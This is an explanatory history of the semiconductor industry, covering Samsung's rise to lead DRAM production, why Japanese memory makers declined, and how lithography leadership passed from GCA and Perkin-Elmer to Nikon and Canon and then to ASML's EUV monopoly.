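At the end of the 1980s, DRAM makers had to decide when to move from six-inch wafers to eight-inch ones. The larger wafer held 1.8 times as many chips, and a production line for it normally cost 1.4 times as much per wafer. The equipment cost per chip would therefore fall to 78% of the six-inch figure, provided the fab could raise its yield. Only IBM had already switched. Most firms waited, but Samsung ordered its equipment during a recession, when toolmakers were giving large discounts to buyers willing to try their new machines. Its line cost only 1.2 times as much per wafer as a six-inch one, which reduced the equipment cost per chip to 67%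 of the six-inch figure. The new lines began producing DRAM in 1992, the year Samsung became the largest producer.

From 1987 to 1992, Samsung's chip division put about 40% of its revenue into plant and equipment, roughly double the industry average. Between 1988 and 1991 it invested an estimated $396 million a year in DRAM alone, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, the biggest Japanese investor. From 1993 to 2000 it spent almost five times as much as the average of the four main Japanese firms. It raised its spending again in 1998 while competitors were cutting theirs, and in 2001 it was early to make DRAM on 12-inch wafers.

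A company can invest during a slump only if somebody will cover its losses. Samsung was a *chaebol*, a family-controlled conglomerate with businesses in many industries. Its memory business lost money for its first seven years, and Shin thinks it could have folded without help from the rest of the group. The whole group's sales in 1987 were $21.1 billion, close to Hitachi's $23.6 billion and Toshiba's $20.2 billion. The difference was that Samsung's owning family could commit the group to one business through years of losses, whereas professional managers ran the Japanese companies.

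Accounts differ on how much the Korean state mattered. In the 1970s it steered bank credit to the chaebol for a drive into heavy industry, which made them rich enough to attempt chips. But in the early 1980s officials were trying to reduce overcapacity and did not welcome Samsung's plan. A state research institute advised that a chip industry needed a population of more than 100 million, an income per head above $10,000 and a home market for over half its output, and Korea met none of these conditions. Shin concludes that the initiative came from the companies. Joo credits Korea's rapid rise to the decision of government and industry in the mid-1980s to concentrate on DRAM, and Shirley (2022), in *Don't Forget about Memory*, stresses decades of subsidy by Asian governments. The dates support Shin on the entry into DRAM, since the joint research project began three years later. State help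 may still have contributed to the catch-up that followed, and the credit policies of the 1970s mattered to both.

### Why the Japanese firms fell behind

One popular explanation is that Japanese firms kept building DRAM to mainframe standards after demand had moved to personal computers. Mainframes were large computers that had to run reliably for many years, and in the early 1980s their makers were the most demanding buyers of DRAM. Japanese firms won them over with quality. Personal computer makers cared more about price, and on this view Japanese firms were charging them for reliability they didn't need.

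The evidence for over-engineering is indirect. Chuma and Hashimoto compared the sizes of 16M chips, since a smaller chip is cheaper to make. By 1996 NEC had shrunk its chip to 71% of the area of its 1991 version, but Micron was selling one at 28% of that 1991 area. Micron could therefore make about two and a half times as many chips as NEC from the same silicon, which the Japanese press called the "Micron shock". Samsung's 16M chip was only slightly smaller than NEC's in 1994, but late in 1995 Samsung released a version a third smaller. These figures show that Japanese chips had become expensive to make, which could have resulted from excessive quality or from slow redesign.

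There is better evidence that Japanese firms were slow. An American survey in the early 1990s found that Japanese fabs still had the best yields but took longer than American ones to process a wafer. Samsung then cut the time it needed to make a 64M chip from 90 days in early 1996 to just over 30 in late 1998, when Japanese firms took 60 or more. If the price of a chip halves within a year, as the 128M chip's did, a chip that spends 30 extra days in the fab sells for over 5% less. NEC was also slower than Micron to use one of its own inventions, a way of roughening the surface inside each memory cell so that the cell could hold more charge. Micron was the first to use it in a 64M chip, in 1997. NEC and Samsung both followed a year later, after Samsung had signed agreements to develop memory technology jointly with NEC.

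Meanwhile, Japanese managers had come to see DRAM as a commodity with poor margins, and in the early 1990s they moved investment into custom logic chips. American merchant firms had made a similar choice in 1985 and did well with microprocessors. Shin regards the neglect of DRAM as Japan's central mistake. He thinks Samsung probably had no alternative to DRAM, because it had already invested heavily there and was too far behind to move into other kinds of chip.

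Shin also thinks the Japanese leaders, Toshiba and NEC, chose the wrong way to build the 4M memory cell. They dug the capacitor into the silicon as a trench, while Samsung and Hitachi stacked it on top. In his account, low yields forced Toshiba and NEC to switch to stacking, which let Hitachi and then Samsung overtake them. Toshiba's switch looks doubtful, because the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Larger and faster DRAM; radical change in the DRAM business* describes Toshiba still using and improving the trench cell in the 1990s.

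The yen rose from about 240 to the dollar in 1985 to under 100 in 1995, which made Japanese chips more expensive abroad. It also rose against the Korean won for about 25 years, which Chuma and Hashimoto consider a large long-term advantage for Samsung. But they do not think exchange rates explain the timing of Japan's fall. Japanese firms' sales kept pace with the world DRAM market while the yen rose, and dropped suddenly only when memory prices collapsed in 1996.

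Japanese companies stayed in DRAM for years after the country's financial bubble burst at the start of the 1990s. That timing also counts against The Globalist's *Memory Loss* (2002), in which the economist Everett Ehrlich argues that they quit when the burst left them short of cash. Ehrlich also blames the structure of the Japanese conglomerates, which made both chips and the products that used them, but Samsung had the same structure.

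Chuma and Hashimoto blame how Japanese firms were organised. As DRAM became more complicated, researchers, fabs and sales staff had to work closely together, but in Japanese companies they were too separate. High prices under the trade agreement hid this weakness until 1996. Their explanation fits the timing better than the yen or the bubble does, and it is compatible with Shin's emphasis on mass production. Neither study can show how much better the Japanese firms would have done if they had invested as heavily as Samsung.

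### From five producers to Elpida

Samsung released the first 128M chip in 1998. NEC and Toshiba answered with their own in 1999, and the extra supply helped drive the price down. Fujitsu had already left commodity DRAM in December 1998. NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM businesses in a new company, Elpida, at the end of 1999. Toshiba left in 2001 and sold its operation to Micron, and Mitsubishi withdrew in 2002 and transferred its business to Elpida.

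Korea's industry went through a similar consolidation. After the 1997 financial crisis, Hyundai merged its memory business with LG's to form Hynix, which was close to collapse by 2002. It survived and became the second-largest DRAM maker in 2004, and the SK conglomerate later bought it.

Elpida was still much smaller than Samsung when the 2008 financial crisis reached the memory market. By May 2009, DRAM makers worldwide had lost about $20 billion in 18 months, according to *The Great Escape, Part I* (Denali Blog, 2009). The Japanese government bailed Elpida out that year, but the company went bankrupt in 2012, with the yen close to a record high. Micron bought it in 2013, and its share of the world memory market rose from about 13% to 22%, mainly because of the purchase. Micron, which had licensed its 64K design to Samsung thirty years earlier, also acquired Japan's last DRAM fab in the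 deal.

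## How did GCA and Perkin-Elmer lose lithography to Nikon and Canon?

The Japanese chipmakers that took over the memory market in the 1980s also changed who made lithography machines. In the late 1970s, American toolmakers, led by Perkin-Elmer of Connecticut and GCA of Massachusetts, had nearly 90% of the lithography market. By the late 1980s the American share was below 20%, according to Pieczulewski's *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers* (1995). Nikon and Canon, two Japanese camera makers, had most of the rest. As with memory, no export controls restricted the challengers. Nikon could take apart a GCA machine to learn how it worked, and its customers could run the two companies' machines side by side.

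### Two American machines

Contact printing, which most fabs used until the mid-1970s, wore out masks so fast that Texas Instruments threw them away after six to ten uses. Invention & Technology's *The Near Impossibility Of Making A Microchip* describes how Perkin-Elmer separated the mask from the wafer. The company's first attempt, under a 1967 US Air Force contract, was a projector with 16 lens elements. Glass bends each wavelength by a different amount, so the lenses formed a sharp image only in a narrow band of ultraviolet and wasted most of the lamp's light.

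Abe Offner, one of the company's optical designers, replaced the lenses with two curved mirrors, which reflect all wavelengths alike. The mirrors distorted the image everywhere except in a thin ring, where their errors cancelled out. The machine therefore lit only a curved slit about a millimetre wide and swept the mask and wafer through it together in 10 to 12 seconds.

Perkin-Elmer launched this projection aligner, the Micralign, in 1973 and sold the first one to Texas Instruments a year later for $98,000. Masks now lasted for at least 100,000 exposures, but higher yields saved more money. The yield on Intel's 8086 processor was 20% with contact printing and 60% with the Micralign. By the early 1980s, more than 2,000 of the machines were in use.

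GCA developed its stepper from a camera for making masks and began selling it in 1978. The stepper's main advantage over projection aligners was fewer defects. It reduced the mask pattern tenfold, so a speck one micrometre wide on the mask became too small to print. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Reduction Projection Exposure System (Stepper)* finds little difference in resolution between the stepper and the best aligners. Chip History's *GCA* credits the stepper with one-micrometre features, five times finer than projection aligners could print. The fivefold gap looks exaggerated, since Perkin-Elmer had designed its Micralign aligner to resolve two micrometres.

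According to Chip History's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history*, by the market researcher Dan Hutcheson, a stepper cost $600,000 and exposed 11 wafers an hour, while an aligner cost about $240,000 and exposed 40. A fab therefore had to spend nine times as much on steppers for the same output. But good steppers left about one defect per square inch, compared with about four for aligners. Hutcheson does not specify whether those counts apply to each masking layer. If they do, the yield formula gives 73% for the stepper and 28% for the aligner on an eight-layer chip measuring 0.2 inches on a side. Hutcheson's firm calculated that a good 64K DRAM cost about a fifth as much to make with a stepper.

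Fabs had to learn how to get those yields. A speck large enough to survive the reduction printed again in every field, and these repeating defects stopped the American memory maker Mostek when it built a production line entirely around steppers. Japanese fabs limited the problem by keeping the optics spotless and always using the same machine for a given layer. They had moved to steppers first because Perkin-Elmer was slow to ship aligners to Japan, for reasons Hutcheson calls complicated. That delay helped create demand for the steppers that replaced Perkin-Elmer's aligners.

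### From prototype to market leader

Nikon had supplied lenses for mask-making cameras in the 1960s and had suggested to GCA that such a camera could expose wafers directly. In the late 1970s, as Nikon's camera business matured, MITI encouraged the company to enter the stepper market. Neither Nikon nor Canon belonged to the VLSI project, the joint research programme of Japan's chipmakers, but the project ordered prototypes from both. The project paid only a fifth to a quarter of what Canon spent on developing its machine. Pieczulewski thinks the specifications were more valuable than the money, because the toolmakers learned from them what five very large customers would want.

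Nikon began work on its stepper in 1977 and delivered a prototype to the VLSI project in 1978, the year GCA put its own stepper on sale. By one account that Pieczulewski quotes, Nikon's first attempt was "a very lousy machine". Even so, Japanese chipmakers installed it next to a GCA stepper and spent three or four years helping Nikon improve it.

The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *g-line stepper* dates Nikon's first commercial model to 1980. The museum's *Development and Commercialization of Steppers (Nikon and Canon)* gives 1981, and Pieczulewski dates Nikon's market entry to the same year. The 1980 date may mark the launch and 1981 the first substantial sales. In 1981 Nikon also released a better machine, which reduced the pattern fivefold instead of tenfold. It exposed a field 15 millimetres square, up from 10, or 2.25 times the area, and throughput nearly tripled.

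GCA did not sell a fivefold stepper until 1983, two years after Nikon. Canon followed in 1983 or 1984. It already made aligners, and had settled lawsuits with Perkin-Elmer over them by agreeing on royalties. According to Hutcheson, a small rogue team developed Nikon's fivefold stepper while the company's main effort went into a tenfold design that it later abandoned.

GCA had 90% of the world stepper market in 1980, according to *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership* (Chuma and Aoshima, 2003). Nikon took 20% of the Japanese market in 1981, became the largest supplier there in 1983, and had 60% in 1984, twice GCA's share. In 1985 Nikon and GCA were about level in the world stepper market. Nikon and Canon then together held 70–75% of the lithography market until about 1995. The Japanese museum gives their joint share as 70–80% until around 2000, but in Chuma and Aoshima's figures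 it had dropped to 57% by then.

American toolmakers lost their position mainly because their sales didn't grow with the market. World sales of lithography and associated equipment rose from $415 million in 1982 to $1.2 billion in 1989, while American companies' sales fell from $240 million to $215 million. Those amounts imply that their share fell from 58% to 18%, although Pieczulewski's charts show 62% and 21%. The table gives his market-share figures for the main companies.

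| Company | 1982 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Perkin-Elmer's lithography business | 32.6% | 5.8% |
| GCA | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| Canon | 15.8% | 24.1% |
| Nikon | 13.5% | 37.9% |

Perkin-Elmer accounts for most of the American decline between those two years. GCA's figures don't show that its revenue passed $300 million in 1984 and then halved in 1985. Its 1989 share also looks high for a company that reportedly sold only a handful of steppers over the next few years.

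### Lenses, breakdowns and customers

GCA bought its lenses from the German firm Zeiss. Nikon had made microscope lenses since 1925 and did all its lens-making itself, including the final polishing. Industry experts told Chuma and Aoshima that Nikon and Canon had the better projection lenses until the mid-1990s. Making its own lenses also let Nikon design the optics and the rest of the machine together. But dependence on Zeiss alone doesn't explain GCA's failure, since the Dutch firm ASML later overtook Nikon with Zeiss lenses.

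There is more direct evidence about reliability. A former GCA executive, whose account Pieczulewski reproduces from a US government study, said that by 1980 Japanese users found GCA's stepper unreliable, slow and difficult to operate. They complained that GCA kept patching faults instead of fixing their causes. Japanese chipmakers had previously accepted machines that passed American tests, but they now set their own standards. GCA knew this but did not respond, because it believed that a machine good enough for American fabs should satisfy Japanese ones. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Computer Chip Venture Faces Setback* reported that breakdowns of GCA machines also stopped very expensive production lines in American fabs and turned many plant managers against the company.

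Meanwhile, the market was moving towards Japan, where Nikon was based. Japanese firms now made most of the world's DRAM and were eager to work with Japanese toolmakers. When Korean firms started making memory, they also bought mostly from Nikon, whose steppers already suited high-volume memory production.

American chipmakers switched too, which loyalty to local suppliers does not explain. Intel first backed Censor, a Liechtenstein company, to develop a stepper, but the machine was expensive and came too late. Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore said in an interview quoted by SemiWiki that Intel ended up with Japanese machines because they were the best available. Nikon had overtaken GCA in Japan two years before the 1985 slump, so the slump can't have started GCA's decline, but it did cut GCA's sales just when the company most needed money to fix its machines.

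### Architectural innovation

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) gives the best-known explanation for these upsets. It distinguishes a product's components from its architecture, which is how the components fit and work together. A company that makes ceiling fans already knows how to make the blade, motor and controller that a portable fan needs. But a portable fan's motor sits beside the user in a small housing, so its size, noise and weight affect the rest of the design in new ways. Henderson and Clark call this kind of change an architectural innovation because it changes the links between components but keeps the basic idea behind each one.

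Such changes are dangerous because a successful firm stops thinking about architecture. Once an industry has settled on a standard design, each firm organises its engineers by component. They talk to the colleagues whose parts affect their own, learn which information they can ignore, and try the fixes that worked before. Their knowledge of how the parts interact becomes implicit in these habits. When the architecture changes, the firm still understands every component, so it believes it understands the new product, whereas a radical innovation makes it obvious that the old knowledge is out of date.

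Their most detailed example is Kasper Instruments, which had about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. That year it added a proximity mode, in which the mask is held just above the wafer. Kasper's contact machines already had a mechanism to separate the mask and wafer during alignment. The mechanism's precision hardly mattered in those machines, because the mask and wafer touched during exposure. In proximity mode it had to hold the mask exactly parallel to the wafer at exactly the right height, but Kasper changed it only slightly. When customers complained about poor images, Kasper blamed errors in their processing, the usual cause of trouble with contact machines. Its engineers then examined Canon's much better proximity aligner, missed the redesigned gap mechanism, and called the machine a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

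GCA also dismissed Nikon's stepper as a copy at first. When it recognised the threat, it could improve individual components but struggled to see how Nikon had integrated the optics with the rest of the machine, because few of its engineers were responsible for the connections between components. Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how each component of the aligner and the stepper would progress, but did not foresee how better lenses and resists would together favour the stepper.

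The table compares the leader in each type of machine with an established firm that also tried to sell that type. Shares are of cumulative, inflation-adjusted sales up to 1986. Henderson and Clark classify Nikon's machines as a second generation of stepper, with larger lenses and separate alignment at each field.

| Type of machine | Leader | Established rival |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
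| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

Henderson and Clark collected data on every development project in the lithography industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. But they chose lithography partly because it offered several examples of leaders falling to architectural innovation, so their study cannot show how often leaders survive such innovation.

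The table also makes the order of events look neater than it was. Perkin-Elmer's scanning aligner went on sale in 1974, several years before Canon's proximity aligner caught on, so Perkin-Elmer did not displace Canon as an established leader. Canon later sold scanning aligners and then steppers, and by 1989 it was the world's second-largest lithography company, so a firm could evidently carry its experience from one architecture to the next.

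The theory explains well why GCA was slow to match Nikon's design, but it is less useful for explaining why GCA's existing machines kept breaking down. The former executive's testimony also suggests that GCA heard its customers' complaints clearly enough but misjudged how much they mattered. Henderson and Clark accept that other factors contributed to the fall of Kasper, Perkin-Elmer and GCA.

### The attempt to save GCA

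General Signal, an American company, bought GCA in 1988. That same year, the research consortium Sematech began operating with about $200 million a year from American chipmakers and the government. Neither Sematech nor GCA disclosed how much of that money went to GCA, but Hutcheson estimated it at $60–80 million over five years.

With the money, GCA sharply improved its quality, and many in the industry considered its newest stepper better than anything from Nikon or Canon. In January 1993 Sematech announced that it had made chips with circuits 0.35 micrometres wide, then the leading edge, using only American equipment. GCA's stepper was central to the demonstration.

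Three months later GCA was nearly out of business. Chipmakers chose their lithography supplier years before placing large orders, and technical faults in 1990 had lost GCA the contracts that would have brought in sales by 1993. It could not expect many orders for its current machine for at least two more years. Some potential buyers remembered the breakdowns of the 1980s. Others liked the new stepper but feared that GCA would not survive to service it, and by not buying they made its closure more likely. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Clinton administration was urging AT&T, Motorola and others to join a buyout, and that a sale to a foreign company was politically very unlikely. No rescuer came forward, and General Signal closed GCA in May 1993, according to *FAB / Vol. II*.

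Japanese chipmakers had spent years helping Nikon turn a poor prototype into a good machine. American chipmakers jointly paid for research at GCA but would not risk their own production lines on the result, because they could buy from Nikon or Canon instead. Chipmakers under an embargo don't have that alternative, so they may be willing to use a local toolmaker's machine and help improve it, even if it is much worse than GCA's was.

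### Perkin-Elmer's last machine

Perkin-Elmer had responded to the stepper by trying to improve its aligner, which could still expose a whole wafer much faster than a stepper could. It moved to shorter, deep-ultraviolet wavelengths, but no suitable resist was on the market. Chip History says only IBM had the resources to develop one.

The two companies then worked together on the Micrascan, an early scanner. Perkin-Elmer later sold its lithography business to Silicon Valley Group, a Californian maker of other chipmaking equipment. The Micrascan that came with it ran for less than an hour on average before failing, according to Silicon Valley Group's chief executive, Papken Der Torossian. His company spent two and a half years and tens of millions of dollars developing a version that worked.

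After GCA closed, Silicon Valley Group was the last American company in the main lithography market. In 1992 Philips had offered to sell ASML to the company for $60 million, about the lowest estimate of what Sematech spent on GCA. Der Torossian recalled in an oral history interview quoted by SemiWiki that he didn't have the cash. He proposed a joint venture instead, but Philips declined. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group for $1.6 billion.

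## How did ASML displace Nikon and Canon?

Philips offered to sell ASML for $60 million in 1992. Ten years later, ASML was the world's largest maker of lithography machines, with about half the market, up from less than 10% in 1990. It overtook Nikon and Canon with DUV machines, while EUV was still a laboratory project. EUV then turned ASML's lead into a monopoly, because Nikon and Canon gave up trying to build EUV machines.

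### A late entrant

Philips, the Dutch electronics group, began work on a stepper in 1971, seven years before GCA put one on sale. Its first machine was far too slow. A later version worked better, but it cost too much to build only for Philips' own fabs, and Philips had no experience of selling such equipment. Several American companies, including GCA and Perkin-Elmer, took an interest, but the talks failed, according to ASML's history of its first two decades (ASML, 2004).

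Philips finally found a partner in ASM International, a small Dutch company that made chipmaking equipment other than lithography machines. On 1 April 1984 the two companies set up ASML as an equal joint venture. Industry experts thought there was no need for another lithography supplier, and the engineers Philips transferred to ASML saw the move as a delayed layoff.

ASML found few customers at first, and in 1988 ASM International pulled out because it could no longer fund the losses. Philips was also cutting costs, but according to ASML's *History*, a Philips board member, Henk Bodt, persuaded his colleagues to pay once more. ASML spent the money on the PAS 5500, a stepper launched in 1991, which won it enough large customers to make a profit. Philips had also co-founded TSMC, then a new foundry in Taiwan. From the mid-1990s ASML had about half of the Taiwanese market, so it grew with new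 chipmakers while Nikon and Canon depended on established Japanese ones.

The table shows how the world market shifted. Chuma and Aoshima give the figures up to 2002, and the last row comes from VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024).

| Period | ASML | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 14% | 45% | 29% |
| 1998 | 23% | 44% | 23% |
| 2000 | 30% | 36% | 21% |
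| First half of 2002 | 45% | 31% | 20% |
| About 2024 | About 90% | About 10% with Canon | About 10% with Nikon |

The explanation for ASML's rise has to begin in the 1990s. ASML doubled its share between 1995 and 2000, before it bought Silicon Valley Group and before it sold the twin-stage and immersion machines that are often credited for its success. Nikon's worst year was 1999, when its share dropped from 44% to 35%.

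### Why making everything in-house stopped paying

Nikon and Canon lost share partly because their best customers, the Japanese memory makers, were themselves losing ground. In *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry*, the economist Hiroyuki Chuma (2005) tested how much this mattered by comparing each toolmaker's share from 1986 to 2003 with changes in world chip sales, and in Japan's part of them, two years earlier. Nikon's share did fall when Japanese chipmakers did badly, but from 1998, when DUV machines first outsold older types, it was lower than its customers' troubles can explain. The 18 yearly figures are too few to separate the effect of the new light source from that of anything else that changed at about the same time.

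A common explanation is that ASML won by outsourcing. It designed and assembled its machines but bought the lenses from Zeiss and the stages, which hold and move the wafer and mask, from Philips. Its own assembly plants added less than 10% of the value. Nikon and Canon made their own lenses and stages and most of their software. All three companies bought their lasers, mainly from Cymer in California. On this view, specialists improved each part faster than Nikon or Canon could, and ASML only had to assemble the parts.

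Chuma gives two reasons to doubt this. First, ASML and its suppliers Zeiss and Philips were, as a group, about as integrated as Nikon. Zeiss and Philips worked for ASML under exclusive contracts, Philips let ASML use its lithography patents for free, and ASML lent money to Zeiss, which repaid one loan in lenses.

Second, engineers had to tune each machine, because the finished machine had to be more precise than anyone could make its individual parts. ASML took 4 to 10 days to assemble a machine, 20 to 30 to adjust it in the factory, and another 20 to 30 to adjust it at the customer's site. Nikon took 6 to 10, 40 to 60, and 30 to 50 days for the same steps. But around 2001, Japanese chipmakers told Chuma and Aoshima that ASML no longer had an advantage in production time.

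Chuma thinks the real difference was how the companies coped with growing complexity. From the mid-1990s, fabs began to print features smaller than the wavelength of the light they used. They did this by lowering k₁, the process factor in the resolution formula, which meant lighting the mask at an angle and distorting its pattern to correct for the way light spreads. An engineer at one Japanese mask maker said a mask that once took an hour to write now took 24 hours. When a line printed badly, the fault could lie in the mask, the resist, the lens or some combination, and a toolmaker could rarely find it on its own.

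Chuma calls ASML's advantage "interim modularity". If engineers divide a machine into clearly bounded blocks, everyone working on it has a shared understanding of its structure, even while the blocks still interfere with one another. An outside chemist can see which block a fault probably comes from and whom to ask about it. This helps during development even if the finished blocks, unlike the parts of a personal computer, need adjusting to fit together. The shared understanding includes how components affect each other, which Henderson and Clark found that GCA didn't know.

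His best evidence concerns IMEC, a Belgian research institute where ASML installed most of its prototypes. In a 1999 project on 193-nanometre lithography, seven ASML researchers worked with 13 from five chipmakers, including Intel and Texas Instruments, and more than 15 from five resist makers. The resist makers could test new products on ASML's machine and keep the results private. ASML found out what was wrong with its machine before selling it widely.

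Nikon and Canon had no such meeting place and usually worked with one partner at a time. Their Japanese customers had helped Nikon fix its first stepper, but they also guarded the details of how they made chips. A Canon executive told Chuma and Aoshima that until the mid-1990s toolmakers knew almost nothing about what happened in their customers' clean rooms, and found out only when something went badly wrong. American and European chipmakers had opened up much earlier.

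Chuma also counted papers at the industry's main lithography conference. From the mid-1990s ASML, Philips and Zeiss often published with outside chipmakers and suppliers, while most of Nikon's and Canon's papers had no outside co-authors. A third piece of evidence is how ASML documented its control software, which ran to more than ten million lines. For its twin-stage scanner, ASML drew the software's structure in a standard graphical notation so that engineers could see which modules depended on which. Chuma found no sign that Nikon or Canon had done the same.

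This is good evidence that ASML collaborated earlier and more widely than its rivals. It is weaker evidence that a modular design made the collaboration possible, because a small company with few research scientists had to seek outside help anyway. In their earlier paper, Chuma and Aoshima treated the design partly as a result of ASML's weak position and denied that the design was a major source of the company's success.

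The design did, however, make the move from steppers to scanners easier. ASML kept the body of the PAS 5500 throughout the 1990s and usually changed only one or two things at a time. Its DUV stepper already reduced the mask pattern fourfold, and its first scanner kept that ratio. Nikon and Canon changed the ratio only when they moved to scanners, so they had to redesign lenses and stages together. They were also losing their advantage in optics, because new instruments that measured lens errors precisely allowed all three companies to reach similar quality by the late 1990s.

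### The twin-stage scanner and Silicon Valley Group

In 2001 ASML introduced the TWINSCAN, a scanner with two wafer tables. It measures and aligns one wafer while exposing another, whereas a machine with a single table has to alternate between the two steps. If measuring and aligning took 15 seconds and exposure 25, a single-table machine would finish 90 wafers an hour and a two-table machine 144.

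In practice the advantage in speed was smaller and did not last. In Chuma's list of 193-nanometre scanners, ASML's 2001 model processes 93 wafers an hour, compared with 88 for Canon's and 78 for Nikon's. By 2003 ASML's new model was the slowest of the three. The second table probably improved accuracy more than speed, because the machine could measure each wafer thoroughly without delaying the next. ASML also reached a resolution of 100 nanometres in 2001, a year before its rivals.

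Nikon sued, claiming that ASML's scanners infringed seven of its patents, and in 2004 ASML and Zeiss agreed to pay Nikon about $145 million. Nikon was therefore still inventing things its competitors needed after it had lost the lead.

ASML's purchase of Silicon Valley Group in 2001 gave it a better chance of selling to Intel, which had bought Silicon Valley Group's machines. The US government approved the sale after a long security review and made ASML divest Tinsley, a subsidiary that made precision optics. Adding Silicon Valley Group's sales would have raised ASML's 2000 market share from 30% to 37%, one point above Nikon's. The purchase therefore accounts for roughly half of the rise from 30% to 45% by early 2002.

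### Water instead of a new laser

The industry expected to move from 193-nanometre lasers to 157-nanometre lasers. The new wavelength needed different resists, which Chuma and Aoshima described as the most serious bottleneck. It also needed lenses made of calcium fluoride crystal, because ordinary lens glass absorbs too much light at that wavelength. ASML still installed a 157-nanometre scanner at IMEC in 2004.

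The alternative was immersion, which kept the 193-nanometre laser. Light has a shorter wavelength in water, about 134 nanometres in this case. With k₁ at its limit of 0.25, the resolution formula gives these half-pitches:

- 193 nm, dry, aperture 0.93: 52 nm
- 157 nm, dry, aperture 0.93: 42 nm
- 193 nm, immersion, aperture 1.35: 36 nm

Immersion could therefore print finer lines than the new laser while keeping the existing light source and most of the scanner. An unsigned online account, The Fab's *Lithography Wars*, describes how TSMC researcher Burn Lin attacked the 157-nanometre plan in July 2002 at a workshop that ASML had helped organise. ASML dates its first immersion machine to 2003 and its first for volume production to 2006. A model with an aperture of 1.35 followed in 2007. The two-table design suited immersion because the machine could measure one wafer dry while exposing another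 through water.

Nikon also developed immersion scanners and still sells them, so the switch to immersion did not eliminate ASML's last rival. Immersion also made EUV less urgent, since chipmakers could keep shrinking their chips with machines they already understood.

### Who could join the EUV programme

Research on EUV lithography began in Japan and the United States. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, told a conference that he had formed an image by reflecting soft X-rays, as people then called EUV light. His audience seemed unwilling to believe him. That year AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed similar research to the US government, whose reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres.

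American national laboratories nevertheless took up the idea, and Intel approved $200 million for its own research in 1992. When the Department of Energy stopped funding the work a few years later, Intel kept the researchers together. In 1997 it led the creation of EUV LLC, a consortium that committed $250 million to three national laboratories. Motorola, AMD, Micron, IBM and the German chipmaker Infineon eventually joined. The companies paid all of the laboratories' EUV research costs, and in return the consortium got the rights to the inventions.

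Those rights made membership politically sensitive. At the announcement, reporters' first question was how the government would stop the research from helping Japanese toolmakers, which then led the market. The agreement required members to use the inventions in ways that benefited American manufacturing, and the government would not let the consortium license them to Nikon or Canon.

Intel wanted a strong toolmaker in the programme and pushed for ASML, which joined in 1999 over the objections of some American officials. ASML promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, to buy 55% of the components of its EUV machines from American suppliers, and to share what it learned from a parallel European programme. A Chinese customer later ordered an EUV machine that reportedly had too little American content for Washington to block it. ASML may therefore have missed the 55%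 target, unless it counted components differently.

The exclusion of Japanese suppliers probably did less to prevent strong competition in EUV than a former head of EUV LLC later claimed. Japan had its own publicly funded programme from 1998, which exchanged technical information with the American programme from 2001. In 2003 Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to keep Nikon committed to EUV. By 2007 Nikon was planning to ship two prototypes, only a year after ASML had delivered its first.

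Still, the exclusion kept Nikon and Canon from licensing the American laboratories' inventions while ASML was learning from them. Washington had not restricted Nikon this way in the 1980s. It excluded the two companies to protect American industry, and in doing so probably helped create the single supplier on which its controls against China now depend.

### From prototype to production

EUV LLC built a test machine but closed in 2004 without solving the problems of production. At a conference in 2005, one speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV. ASML shipped its first two prototypes in 2006, one to IMEC and one to a research centre in New York State, where researchers used it to make the first EUV test chips in 2008. Masks had too many defects, resists were not sensitive enough, and the light source was too weak.

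The light source took longest to fix. Mirrors for EUV light reflect only about 70% of what reaches them, so after 11 reflections about 2% (0.7¹¹) is left. If a resist needs 20 millijoules per square centimetre, a 300 mm wafer needs about 14 joules. One watt at the wafer delivers that in 14 seconds, but a tenth of a watt takes more than two minutes. A machine with a weak source could still print excellent test chips, but it was far too slow for a factory.

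In 2010 ASML shipped a pre-production machine to a Samsung research site. It cost $120 million, compared with the $15–20 million toolmakers had quoted in 2001. ASML was running short of cash, and in 2012 it asked its largest customers to invest. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each, to buy shares and fund further research.

Later that year ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, which was developing the light source, and completed the purchase in 2013. Engineers at Cymer and ASML solved the problem with help from Trumpf, a German laser maker. In the design that worked, the laser hits each droplet of tin twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into glowing plasma.

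ASML shipped its first EUV production system in 2013, but customers did not order machines in batches until 2016. Samsung and TSMC began selling products with EUV-made chips in 2019, and ASML dates the start of high-volume manufacturing to the beginning of 2020. Getting from the first prototypes to commercial chips took about 13 years, with the world's largest chipmakers helping and every foreign supplier willing to sell. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip needs nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 without it.

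### Why Nikon and Canon gave up

Canon had pursued a different X-ray method, which printed through a mask held close to the wafer, and dropped it only in 2001. It then struggled with EUV and by 2009 had decided to abandon it. Nikon divided its effort between EUV and a machine that printed with electron beams. ASML had a similar electron-beam project but abandoned it in early 2001 because the machine would expose too few wafers an hour and serve fewer generations of chips. Nikon continued its electron-beam project until 2005. It left EUV in 2011, when costs were still rising and commercial production was eight years away.

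Nikon left a year before ASML's customers made their investment, so the money can't have caused its exit. But ASML was itself short of cash in 2012, which suggests that two such programmes would have been hard to finance. Very few chipmakers could afford the machines, and a second supplier would have had to recover billions in research costs from its share of their orders.

### How this lead differs from earlier ones

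ASML makes 100% of EUV sales and has less competition there than any earlier leader in lithography had. Even at GCA's peak, Nikon already had a stepper prototype. ASML also leads in immersion lithography, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, but Nikon remains an alternative supplier there. ASML's 90% share of all lithography is not its share of immersion, because the total includes EUV and the older dry machines that Canon and Nikon still sell.

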